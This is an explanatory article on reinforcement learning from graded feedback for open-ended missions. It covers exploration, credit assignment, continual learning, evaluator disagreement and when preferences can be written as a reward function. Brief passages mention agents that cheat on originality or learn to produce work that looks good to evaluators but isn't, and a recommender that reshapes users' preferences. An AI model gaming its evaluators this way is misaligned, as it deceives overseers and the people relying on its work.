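# Open-ended missions in reinforcement learning: learning from graded feedback when nobody can prescribe the best behaviour

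## Reinforcement learning and the two kinds of feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and getting back a number, called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time, without being shown the right move. The field grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the engineering of control systems. One of its early successes was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, which eventually played better than the best people in the world.

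The rules of backgammon settle who has won, but many things people might want from an agent have no such rules. A designer (the person or group who wants something done) may want an agent to explore a cave system, or to make somebody's life go better. The agent's mission is what the designer wants, before anyone turns it into a signal the agent can learn from. A mission is open-ended when nobody can prescribe the best behaviour, because it is unknown, keeps changing or does not exist, but people can still judge what the agent did as better or worse than something else. Exploring a cave system and improving somebody's life are both open-ended missions. The designer's judgement then has to replace the rules, and whether it can do so depends on how the agent uses the numbers it gets as feedback.

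### The loop and what the agent maximises

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divide the situation into an agent and an environment, where the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state of the environment, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, observes a new state, $S_{t+1}$, and goes round again:

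$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It observes whether its battery is high or low, and chooses whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. The person who wrote it decided that one rescue cancels out the reward for three cans.

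The agent's **policy** is its rule for choosing actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr\{A_t = a \mid S_t = s\}$$

The formula gives the probability that the agent does $a$ when the situation is $s$. The robot's policy might be to search whenever the battery is high and to recharge nine times out of ten when it is low. Learning means changing the policy. The formula lets the choice depend only on the latest state, which is fine if that state holds everything about the past that matters for the future, as a chess position more or less does. An agent in a cave can't get all of that from a single glance at a wall, so it needs its history, meaning the full sequence of its observations and actions so far.

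What the agent tries to make large is the **return**, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. Without it, a task that never ends could have an infinite return, whereas with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The discount rate also determines how patient the agent is. Suppose the robot finds a can, finds nothing, finds another can and then runs flat, so that its rewards are 1, 0, 1 and −3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $1 + 0 + 0.81 - 2.187 = -0.377$, which is worse than the 0 it would earn by sitting still. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the same rewards give a return of $1 + 0 + 0.25 - 0.375 = 0.875$, which is better than sitting still.

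The **value** of a state is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Reward and value can differ sharply. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent on a five-by-five grid that loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives the agent 10 points and then moves it to the bottom of the grid. If the agent moves at random (with $\gamma = 0.9$), that square has a value of only 8.8, less than the 10-point reward, because the agent will probably hit the edge after landing at the bottom. If the agent moves as well as possible, the same square has a value of 24.4, because the agent can return to the square and collect the 10 points again.

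Last, a policy $\pi_*$ is an **optimal policy** if no other policy has a higher value from any starting point:

$$v_{\pi_*}(s) \ge v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

When the numbers of states, actions and rewards are finite, at least one optimal policy always exists. Missions with no best behaviour are still possible, because the theorem assumes that someone has already supplied a reward function. Any reward function, however silly, has an optimal policy, but that policy may not serve the mission.

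### Scores and answers

Feedback can be evaluative or instructive, and Sutton and Barto treat this difference as the main thing that sets reinforcement learning apart. Evaluative feedback rates the action the agent took, while instructive feedback gives the correct action, whatever the agent did. Instructive feedback is the basis of supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples with the answers attached, such as labelled pictures of handwritten letters. A picture of a G is labelled G whether the program guessed Q or Z.

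The distinction also applies to feedback from people. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies both numerical ratings and comparisons between behaviours as evaluative. It classifies corrections as instructive because they contain information about what to do instead. The evaluator is whoever does the scoring, which can be the designer, a hired rater, a user or, quite often now, another AI model.

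In the simplest example of the difference, a learner has three actions, whose true average scores are 4, 6 and 9 out of 10. The learner isn't given these averages. It tries the second action and receives a score of 6.

The learner cannot tell from a score of 6 whether it chose the best action. Knowing that the scale goes up to 10 is little help, because there may be no action that scores near 10. If the other two actions averaged 2 and 3, then 6 would be the best available. In fact the third action averages three points more, but the learner can only find this out by trying the other actions. An instructive label would have named the third action whatever the learner had tried, even if it had tried nothing.

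Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, trace this to the logic of searching. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on reaching the name. Someone looking for the better of two options can't stop until they have examined both, including the worse one, because being better is a relation between the two. Barto and Dietterich also write down the quantity that such a learner would presumably like to shrink, its regret:

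$$L(x) = R(x^*) - R(x)$$

where $x$ is the action it took and $x^*$ is the best one. In the example the regret is $9 - 6 = 3$. The trouble is that the learner can't calculate it without knowing $x^*$, and once it knows $x^*$ it has no further use for the calculation. (With an open-ended mission the first half of that predicament is permanent.)

So the learner has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that does not currently look best in order to find out about it. A simple learner keeps a running average for each action and updates it after every new score:

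$$Q_{n+1} = Q_n + \frac{1}{n}\left[R_n - Q_n\right]$$

Here $Q_n$ is the average of the earlier scores and $R_n$ is the latest one, so each update moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the latest score. Now suppose that all three estimates start at zero and the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. After that first 6, it will take the second action forever. The usual simple fix is to have it pick an action at random on, say, one try in ten. Once its averages are roughly right, it will then score about $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 6.33 \approx 8.7$ per try. That is about 0.3 points below the best action's average of 9, compared with 3 points below if it never explores.

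Sutton and Barto ran this kind of comparison on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions and 1,000 tries. The learner that never explored levelled off at about 1 point per try, when the best possible was about 1.55, and it found the best action in only about a third of the problems. The learner that explored on a tenth of its tries usually found the best action. It never chose that action more than 91% of the time, though, because it kept exploring at random even after it had found the best action.

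Noisy rewards make it even harder to find the best action. In an example from *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of McGill University course slides, one action always gives a reward of 8, while another gives 100 with probability 12% and otherwise nothing. The second is better, with an average of 12, but a learner that tries it five times will more often than not see only zeros. The slides recommend never stopping exploration altogether, both for this reason and because the true averages may drift. An action that was worse last year may be the best one now, and this seems true of efforts to improve someone's life as well.

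### Late feedback

In these examples the score arrives straight after the action, but often it comes later. In chess, the only result that counts comes at the end of the game, after dozens of moves, and the agent has to work out which moves led to it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961, and Sutton and Barto regard all the methods in their book as, in a sense, attempts to solve it.

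A crude solution is to credit every move in a game that ended well, blunders included. A better one uses value estimates to pass the result backwards. Sutton and Barto's noughts-and-crosses player keeps an estimate $V$ of its chance of winning from each position. Won positions count as 1, lost or drawn ones as 0, and all the others start at 0.5. As it plays, it nudges the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the one that followed:

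$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\left[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a win raises the value of the position just before it from 0.5 to 0.55. In a later game, the value of the position before that one moves from 0.5 towards 0.55, reaching 0.505. Over many games, the results come to affect the values of earlier positions, back to the opening.

Learning noughts and crosses from graded feedback takes many games, but a program can play against another program all night. A person who reviews an agent's week of work and gives it a 7 has supplied one number for perhaps thousands of actions, and won't do this thousands of times.

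### Why not just copy someone?

All this trial and error looks wasteful if somebody already knows how to do the job. The agent could imitate them. In the plainest version, the designer records what an expert does in each situation and trains the agent, by supervised learning, to do the same. A more roundabout version, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer from the expert's behaviour what reward the expert was maximising, and then trains the agent on that. The inference is never exact, as Sutton and Barto point out, because many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. (A function that gives the same reward for everything makes *any* behaviour optimal.)

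Both versions need an expert, and for some tasks there isn't one. Barto and Dietterich separate tasks that people do easily but can't explain, such as reading handwriting, from tasks that people can't do, or that a few can do only with great difficulty, but whose results people can score. Master-level chess and running a national power grid are their examples of the second kind. There are plenty of examples to copy for handwriting, but there may be none worth copying for a power grid or for a cave that nobody has entered, and an agent that copies a mediocre explorer will be a mediocre explorer too.

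*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes scores as easier for people to give than demonstrations. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) adds that scores given on top of a demonstration may let the agent do better than the person who demonstrated. This is plausible, since most people who can tell a good meal from a bad one could not have cooked the good one. But each score carries less information than a demonstration, as the earlier example of a single 6 showed, so learning from scores takes less human skill but more attempts.

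Sutton has since taken the argument against copying much further. His talk *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), given at the annual conference of the Canadian AI institute Amii, is about moving AI beyond learning solely from human data, towards systems that learn from their own interactions. Such systems still need a reward, and if people's ratings provide it, the systems are still learning partly from human data.

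### A rule for winning

A chess agent can be given a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The rules of the game define success and anyone can check the result, so the designer doesn't need to know how to play well. Sutton and Barto warn against adding rewards for steps such as capturing pieces, because the agent may learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. The designer should use the reward to specify the goal and let the agent discover how to achieve it.

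There is no final position to reward when exploring the cave. The designer could give +1 for every metre of new passage, but would probably get an agent that prefers long, dull tunnels to a short, awkward squeeze with a great chamber behind it. A bonus for chambers might fix that case, but the designer would then be guessing what good exploration consists of in a place nobody has seen. Making a person's life go better is even harder to reward. If the agent talks someone into leaving a comfortable job, which leads to a miserable year and then a much better decade, it is unclear when the +1 should arrive and who is entitled to award it.

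Sutton and Barto concede that some goals, such as making a household robot useful, are hard to turn into a reward. They say that designers in this position generally write a reward function, watch the agent run, decide whether they like its behaviour, then adjust the function and try again. These designers evidently have some standard for telling a better run from a worse one, but they can't write it down.

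One option is to use the evaluator's judgement directly as the reward. The evaluator scores the agent after each expedition or each week, perhaps with a model trained to predict these scores standing in most of the time. The formulas for return, value and policy are the same wherever the rewards come from. But a chess win is worth +1 under rules set before the game began, while a score of 7 out of 10 depends on how the evaluator felt about the part of the agent's behaviour they happened to see. Can such a score replace a rule for winning?

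## What makes a mission open-ended

A mission is open-ended when nobody can prescribe the best behaviour. The best behaviour may be unknown, it may keep changing, or it may not exist because there is always a better one. People may also disagree about what counts as better. A single mission can have all four problems, and scores help a lot with some of them and hardly at all with others.

### A best behaviour that nobody knows

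Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a checkers program that provably plays perfectly, so further learning cannot improve its results. Chess is finite, so it also has a best way to play, but nobody has found it. Under a strict reading of the definition, chess is therefore an open-ended mission, though a very mild one, since it still has a rule for winning.

A mission can have a best behaviour that nobody can prescribe in advance. Exploring a cave can be an example if the designer specifies the goal precisely enough, such as mapping every passage in as few hours as possible. The cave has a finite number of passages, so there is a quickest route through all of them. But working out that route takes a complete map, which the agent has only once the expedition is over. The designer can still see that an expedition that mapped four kilometres in a day did better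 than one that mapped three.

The best choice is harder to discover when the goal is well-being. Someone deciding whether to move to another city may well have a best choice, but if she moves, nobody will ever see the life she would have had by staying. The learner with three actions could always go back and try the others, but Bowling and Elelimy (2025) stress in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that real situations don't repeat like this. For example, a reader can never return to the state they were in before reading a particular sentence. An evaluator can score her life after the move, or compare it with the lives of people who stayed, but this is weaker evidence than a second try.

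### A best behaviour that keeps changing

As an agent explores, the places worth exploring change. A passage that was well worth entering is worth much less once the agent has mapped it.

Behdin and colleagues list several other sources of change that an agent meets after deployment. Machines wear out, seasons change, designers revise their goals, and the agent runs into situations that its training never covered. The agent's own actions also change its environment. For example, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting certain content changes what its users like. The ride-hailing company Lyft has faced similar feedback with a system it introduced in 2021, which keeps learning which driver to send to which passenger. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available later. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

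All of these apply to well-being, and the agent's own influence is the hardest to deal with. After a year of an agent's help, a person may want different things, partly because of that help. It is then unclear whether the agent should have served the earlier wishes or the later ones.

Researchers call learning under such conditions continual reinforcement learning. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, sort its versions by the scope of the change and by what drives it. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, instead define a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning.

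To make "stop learning" precise, they first fix a set of basic policies, $\Lambda_B$, which they call a basis. It might contain every policy that a neural network of a certain size can represent. Learning then means switching from one basic policy to another in the light of experience. An agent $\lambda$ stops learning if, after some history $h$, it behaves for ever like a single member of the basis:

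$$\exists h \;\; \exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B \;\; \forall h' : \quad \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh')$$

Here $h'$ is whatever happens after $h$. The problem is continual if no optimal agent ever stops in this sense. In a continual problem, no member of the basis is optimal, so a designer who searches the basis won't find an optimal policy.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step the world has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching to another version, and the agent can't see which version it is in. They ran two copies of the same learning algorithm 250 times. One kept its step size (the $\alpha$ of the noughts-and-crosses player) at 0.1, while the other gradually shrank it to zero and so stopped learning. The copy that kept learning earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

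If the world has only ten versions, an agent with a good memory could learn all ten, recognise the current one from its experience, and have nothing left to learn. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, object on these grounds that an agent could count as a continual learner while cycling through the same few policies for ever. Abel and colleagues accept that whether a problem is continual depends on the basis, and prove that a different basis can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. They reply that memory and computing power limit the basis in practice. This seems fair, but it means that whether the best behaviour keeps changing depends partly on how much the agent can remember. Their definition has nonetheless caught on, and *Position* and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) both build on it.

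A learner can adapt to change as long as it keeps receiving new scores. A score from last year may be out of date because the person has changed since then.

### Always a better one

Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait or collect a reward. Collecting after $n$ waits gives it $n/(n+1)$ and ends the game, so it gets 1/2 after one wait, 2/3 after two and 9/10 after nine. If the agent knows all this, when should it collect?

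Whatever number of waits anybody proposes, one more is better, because

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} > \frac{n}{n+1}$$

But an agent that follows this advice every time waits for ever and gets nothing, which is worse than collecting after a single wait. There is no optimal policy. (The theorem that guarantees one assumes a finite number of states and rewards, and here there are infinitely many.)

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses nearly the same example. An agent with a known lifespan should wait until its last chance to collect. Hutter writes that "Immortal agents are lazy" because, if the lifespan grows without limit, the agent never collects.

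The standard remedy is to discount. If each wait multiplies the eventual reward by $\gamma$, collecting after $n$ waits is worth

$$\gamma^n \, \frac{n}{n+1}$$

and there is now a best time to stop:

| Waits | Reward | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 0.750 | **0.547** | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.525 | 0.768 |
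| 9 | 0.900 | 0.349 | **0.822** |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.317 | **0.822** |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.116 | 0.779 |

With a discount of 0.9 the agent should wait three times. With 0.99 it should wait nine or ten times, which are equally good. After $n$ waits, another is worthwhile as long as $(n+1)^2 < 1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount of 0.999 would mean 31 waits. The mission is the same in every case, but the discount determines the answer, and a designer who has no preference between early and late rewards has no reason to choose one discount over another. Hutter writes that the designer has to fix the discount in advance, adding "but how?" in brackets. He sees some appeal in a discount that makes the agent more farsighted as it ages, since people seem to plan ahead for perhaps as many years as they have lived. That is also a choice, and nothing in the waiting game justifies it.

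Even with discounting, a mission may have no best policy. In an example from *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), an agent must eventually reach a target while keeping its discounted costs low. Later costs count for less, so whenever the agent plans to set off, it would do better to wait longer.

An agent can also delay for ever when a best behaviour does exist. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes an agent that only has to step from one state to another to score 1. A score of 1 remains reachable while it waits, so an agent that only tries to keep the best reachable score as high as possible can wait for ever and score 0. Requiring the quickest of the best policies prevents this, but that doesn't help in the waiting game, which has no best policies.

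An explorer who always spends one more day preparing is playing something like the waiting game, and learning can have the same structure. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a student who guesses the digits of π. Each day the student offers a teacher a string of digits of any length. The teacher pays the student if the string matches the opening digits of π and fines the student if it contains a mistake. Both the payment and the fine grow with the length of the string. In a formal version, an unknown sequence of whole numbers replaces π, and a student might earn $2^k$ for a correct string of $k$ numbers and lose $2^{k-1}$ for an incorrect one. A student who knows ten numbers can then earn 1,024 a day forever, or risk a fine of 1,024 by guessing the eleventh, for a chance of earning 2,048 a day from then on.

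Arumugam and colleagues prove that it is not optimal for the student to guess every day, or to stop guessing for good at some point. They conjecture that, with these payments, the best student would keep guessing on about half of all days. In the three-action example, by contrast, exploring becomes less and less useful once the averages are roughly right.

Mapping a single cave is not open-ended if the designer wants a fixed level of detail, because eventually there are no passages left. Exploration in general is open-ended, because after the last passage there is a finer survey to make or another cave to map. Well-being is a less clear case. Arumugam and colleagues argue that capping a language model's rewards assumes a known limit to human satisfaction, and that there may be no such limit. But a mission can be open-ended even if satisfaction is limited, for instance because a person has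 only so many hours in a life. In the waiting game, rewards never exceed 1, and there is still no best one.

### Endless novelty

Some researchers use the term "open-ended" for something related but different. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, apply it to a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or game strategies. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that something harder to predict is always on its way:

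$$\forall t,\; \forall T > t,\; \exists T' > T : \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the past (up to $t'$ instead of $t$) makes any given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\; \forall t < t' < T : \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television showing random noise fails the novelty test, because the observer has nothing more to learn after recognising it as noise. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails the learnability test, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. Aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from them and a sufficiently intelligent alien wouldn't find them new.

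This definition captures the never-finished side of exploration well, but it is a poor test of whether a mission is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an open-ended system because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from. But AlphaGo's mission was to win, and the rules of Go define winning. The definition also doesn't distinguish better from worse, except through the observer's choice of which features to predict, so a system that kept inventing new and instructive ways to make people miserable would count as open-ended.

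Under Sigaud and colleagues' simpler definition, a process is open-ended if the observer will always eventually see something new. They concede that a program that counts to higher and higher numbers would satisfy an undemanding observer. Abel and colleagues' definition doesn't help with missions that have no best behaviour either, because it is about what the best agents do, and the waiting game has no best agents.

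### Better according to whom?

A geologist and a conservationist read the reports of two cave expeditions. The first expedition broke through into a new chamber and disturbed a colony of bats, while the second found less and left the bats alone. The geologist scores the expeditions 9 and 4, and the conservationist scores them 2 and 6. If both opinions count equally, the first expedition wins by 5.5 to 5. If the conservationist's opinion has 60% of the weight, the second wins by 5.2 to 4.8. Neither reader is mistaken about what happened in the cave, and a third expedition won't settle which of the two was better.

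Disagreement is probably worse with well-being. Even someone's close friends, knowing everything about how it turned out, may disagree about whether leaving a comfortable job was good for her. One person can also have conflicting judgments. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure. Possible examples are happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Anyone can be made to score the walk and the breakfast, but the scores may not reflect a preference that existed beforehand.

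More scores show the designer more exactly who disagrees with whom, but they don't solve this problem. Somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts and how much. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) deliberately leave these questions out of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, an influential DeepMind proposal for training agents on human feedback, and deal with one agent and one user.

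### Telling a robot what to do

Even when a mission has only one user, that user has to communicate it to the agent. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, provide terms for this, though they use "mission" in a different sense. They call what a designer or user wants a purpose, and the robot's internal representation of it a desire. A desire that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, is a need, and one that the robot learns is a mission. A mission in their sense is therefore what the robot has learned of its user's purpose, which may differ from what the user wants. They call the problem of making the two match the purpose–desire alignment problem.

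Baldassarre and colleagues formally treat a purpose as a set of outcomes, each with a number for how desirable it is, and a correctly learned mission has the same numbers. This assumes that the user already has a number for every outcome, but their own example suggests otherwise. In it, a user asks a robot to visit people during the day and gives it 1 point for each visit. The robot also visits at night, when people are asleep, so the user adds a point for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 for night visits. A night on which the robot does both now earns it −9. Baldassarre and colleagues note that the user may later find even this inadequate and add a penalty for recharging by day.

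The framework's assumptions exclude most of what makes a mission open-ended, but the story about the robot illustrates changing goals rather well. The user could not have listed all these wishes at the start, but she recognised what was wrong when she saw it.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Graded feedback relies on people being able to do what this user did. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. If this holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

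They also give an exception, where judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Suppose the agent has to say whether a cave has a second entrance, and it says yes. Anybody who can tell that this is right already knows the answer. Leike and colleagues' solution is to ask for an explanation as well. If the agent describes the route to the second entrance, the evaluator can go and look.

The assumption is most plausible when the evaluator can see the whole result soon after the work is done. A surveyor can check a cave map by walking a few of the passages on it, which takes much less time than making the map. Finding passages missing from the map takes longer, because the surveyor has to explore the cave again. Originality is also hard to check. An agent asked to draw an original picture can cheat by adapting one existing picture, but a judge would have to know every existing picture to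 rule this out. Some agents also learn to produce work that looks good to the evaluator but isn't.

For well-being, the assumption is plausible over short periods. People can usually tell whether they slept better this week than last week, even if they have no idea how to sleep better. It is much harder for them to tell whether this year's advice will turn out to have been good for them ten years from now, and here judging may be about as hard as doing. A designer who relies on weekly scores is therefore assuming that what improves people's weeks will also be good for them over a decade.

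### An ordinary task with a missing reward?

A sceptic might say that every supposedly open-ended mission is an ordinary task whose reward function nobody has found yet. This is close to the reward hypothesis, the principle that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards. An argument by Leike and colleagues seems to support the sceptic. Let $H$ be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If $H$ isn't empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy produce a history in $H$. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$.

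The sceptic is right when a best behaviour exists but is unknown, as in chess. The same would be true in a cave if the reward were good enough. The sceptic also has a decent answer to the problem of change. A policy that uses the whole history can include every necessary adaptation from the start, like the agent that remembers ten versions of the grid, although such a policy may be too large for any real agent to store.

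The waiting game is harder to dismiss, because the reward for each number of waits is known exactly and there is still no best number. The sceptic can respond by sorting behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones, as the argument about $H$ does. If any reward of at least 0.9 is acceptable, then nine waits are optimal, and so are fifty. But 0.9 is another number that somebody had to choose, and the new reward is the same for fifty waits as for nine, even though fifty earn more under the original reward.

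When people disagree, the difficulty is in defining $H$. The geologist and the conservationist would each define it as a different set, and the argument works equally well for both. Once somebody has chosen between the two sets, the mission may well become an ordinary task, but that choice can't be made by searching for the reward function. The reward in the argument also depends on the agent's entire history, whereas an ordinary reward function depends only on the latest step.

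## When liking can be written as a reward function

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If this is always true, every mission has a reward function, even an open-ended one, and the designer only has to find it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions on what a designer likes and proves that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express the designer's preferences if and only if all five hold. Some ordinary missions break at least one of these conditions, including visiting as many different rooms as possible.

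### Comparing what might happen

Bowling and colleagues start with a designer who compares histories without assigning numbers to them. Because luck plays a part in most missions, she compares probability distributions over histories. For example, one policy might map two kilometres of cave nine times out of ten and get stuck the rest of the time, while another always maps one kilometre. $A \succsim B$ means that she likes distribution $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that she likes them equally.

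The designer likes one policy at least as much as another if, from some step onwards, she always likes its results so far at least as much. A slow start therefore doesn't count against a policy that later pulls ahead for good. An open-ended mission can have a reward function even if no policy is best. In the waiting game, for example, the designer can compare any two numbers of waits, though no number is best. If the agent can see how often it has waited, a simple reward expresses her preferences exactly.

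### Four conditions for a score

Completeness means that the designer can compare any two distributions $A$ and $B$, so that $A \succsim B$, $B \succsim A$, or both. She may like finding a chamber and finding an underground lake equally, but she can't decline to compare them.

Transitivity means that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. A designer who prefers the chamber to the lake, the lake to a fossil and the fossil to the chamber violates transitivity. No scores could match her preferences, because the chamber would have to score higher than itself.

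Independence is about chance. For any third distribution $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C$$

Suppose the designer would rather explore the northern cave than the southern one. She then hears there is a 50% chance of rain, and if it rains, the team will stay at home whichever cave she picked. She should still pick the northern cave, since her choice only matters if it stays dry.

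People violate independence, even though it sounds harmless. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to also prefer the 11% chance of one million.

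Continuity means that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ at which

$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B$$

Let $A$ be finding a great chamber, $B$ mapping an ordinary passage and $C$ losing the robot. Continuity requires that at some level of risk to the robot, the designer is indifferent between trying for the chamber and settling for the passage. A designer violates continuity by refusing to accept even a tiny risk to a human caver's life for any discovery.

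The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if a score $u$ exists that ranks distributions as the designer does and averages over luck:

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of history $h_i$.

### What "twice as much" means

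Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for.

A ranking of results isn't enough to set the rewards. Suppose a designer thinks losing the robot is worst, mapping a passage is better and finding a great chamber is best. The scores 1, 5 and 9 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 3 and 9. The agent can map the passage for certain, or try for the chamber with a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of losing the robot. Trying for the chamber scores $0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 1 = 4.2$ on average, which is less than 5 but more than 3. The agent will therefore map the passage under the first set of scores and try for the chamber under the second, so the designer has to get the gaps between the scores right as well as their order.

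Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe how to measure the gaps. The best result scores 1 and the worst scores 0. To score any other result, the designer finds the gamble between best and worst that she likes exactly as much. If she would swap the passage for an 80% chance of the chamber, but not for a smaller chance, the passage scores 0.8.

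Gambles also give a meaning to "twice as much". Bowling and colleagues show that a designer prefers $A$ to $B$ by twice as much as she prefers $C$ to $D$ if

$$\tfrac{1}{3}A + \tfrac{2}{3}D \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{3}B + \tfrac{2}{3}C$$

If the four score 9, 5, 6 and 4, for instance, the gaps are 4 and 2, and both sides average about 5.67.

A score of 8 isn't necessarily twice as good as a score of 4, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. Adding 10 to every score would turn these two into 18 and 14 without changing any of the designer's choices. Ratios of scores mean something only when the scale has a fixed zero. Bowling and colleagues give a score of 0 to the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. A history that scores 2 is then twice as good as one that scores 1, in the sense that the designer likes a coin toss between the better history and the empty one exactly as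 much as getting the other history for certain.

Twice as much of something useful is often less than twice as good. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, because two million dollars is less than twice as good as 900,000. A designer who gives an agent one point per dollar, or per metre of cave, treats every dollar or metre as equally valuable.

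Rewards add up over time too. Without discounting, two weeks that score 4 each count the same as a week that scores 8 followed by one that scores 0. Few people who give an agent a 7 out of 10 have checked whether that number matches their preferences between gambles, or between different ways of spreading the same total over several weeks.

### From whole histories to single steps

The score $u$ applies to a whole history, but a learning agent needs a reward at every step. An obvious choice is the change in score from each step, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the latest step. The first four conditions are enough for this, but the reward then depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step.

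Let $t \cdot A$ be the distribution $A$ with the step $t$ added at the front. The condition is that every step $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A, \qquad \text{where } q = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

This has the same form as the "twice as much" formula. It means the designer prefers $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$ $\gamma(t)$ times as much as she prefers $A$ to $B$.

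Suppose $t$ is a day stuck in camp, $A$ is a splendid expedition and $B$ is a dull one. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, both sides of the formula are coin tosses between the two expeditions. The day in camp delays the splendid expedition on the left and the dull one on the right, and the designer is indifferent between the two tosses. If $\gamma(t) = 0.5$, a day in camp halves the difference in value between these two expeditions, and it must do the same for any other two. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead assume that the designer can ignore the past when she compares futures, a simpler condition with nearly the same effect.

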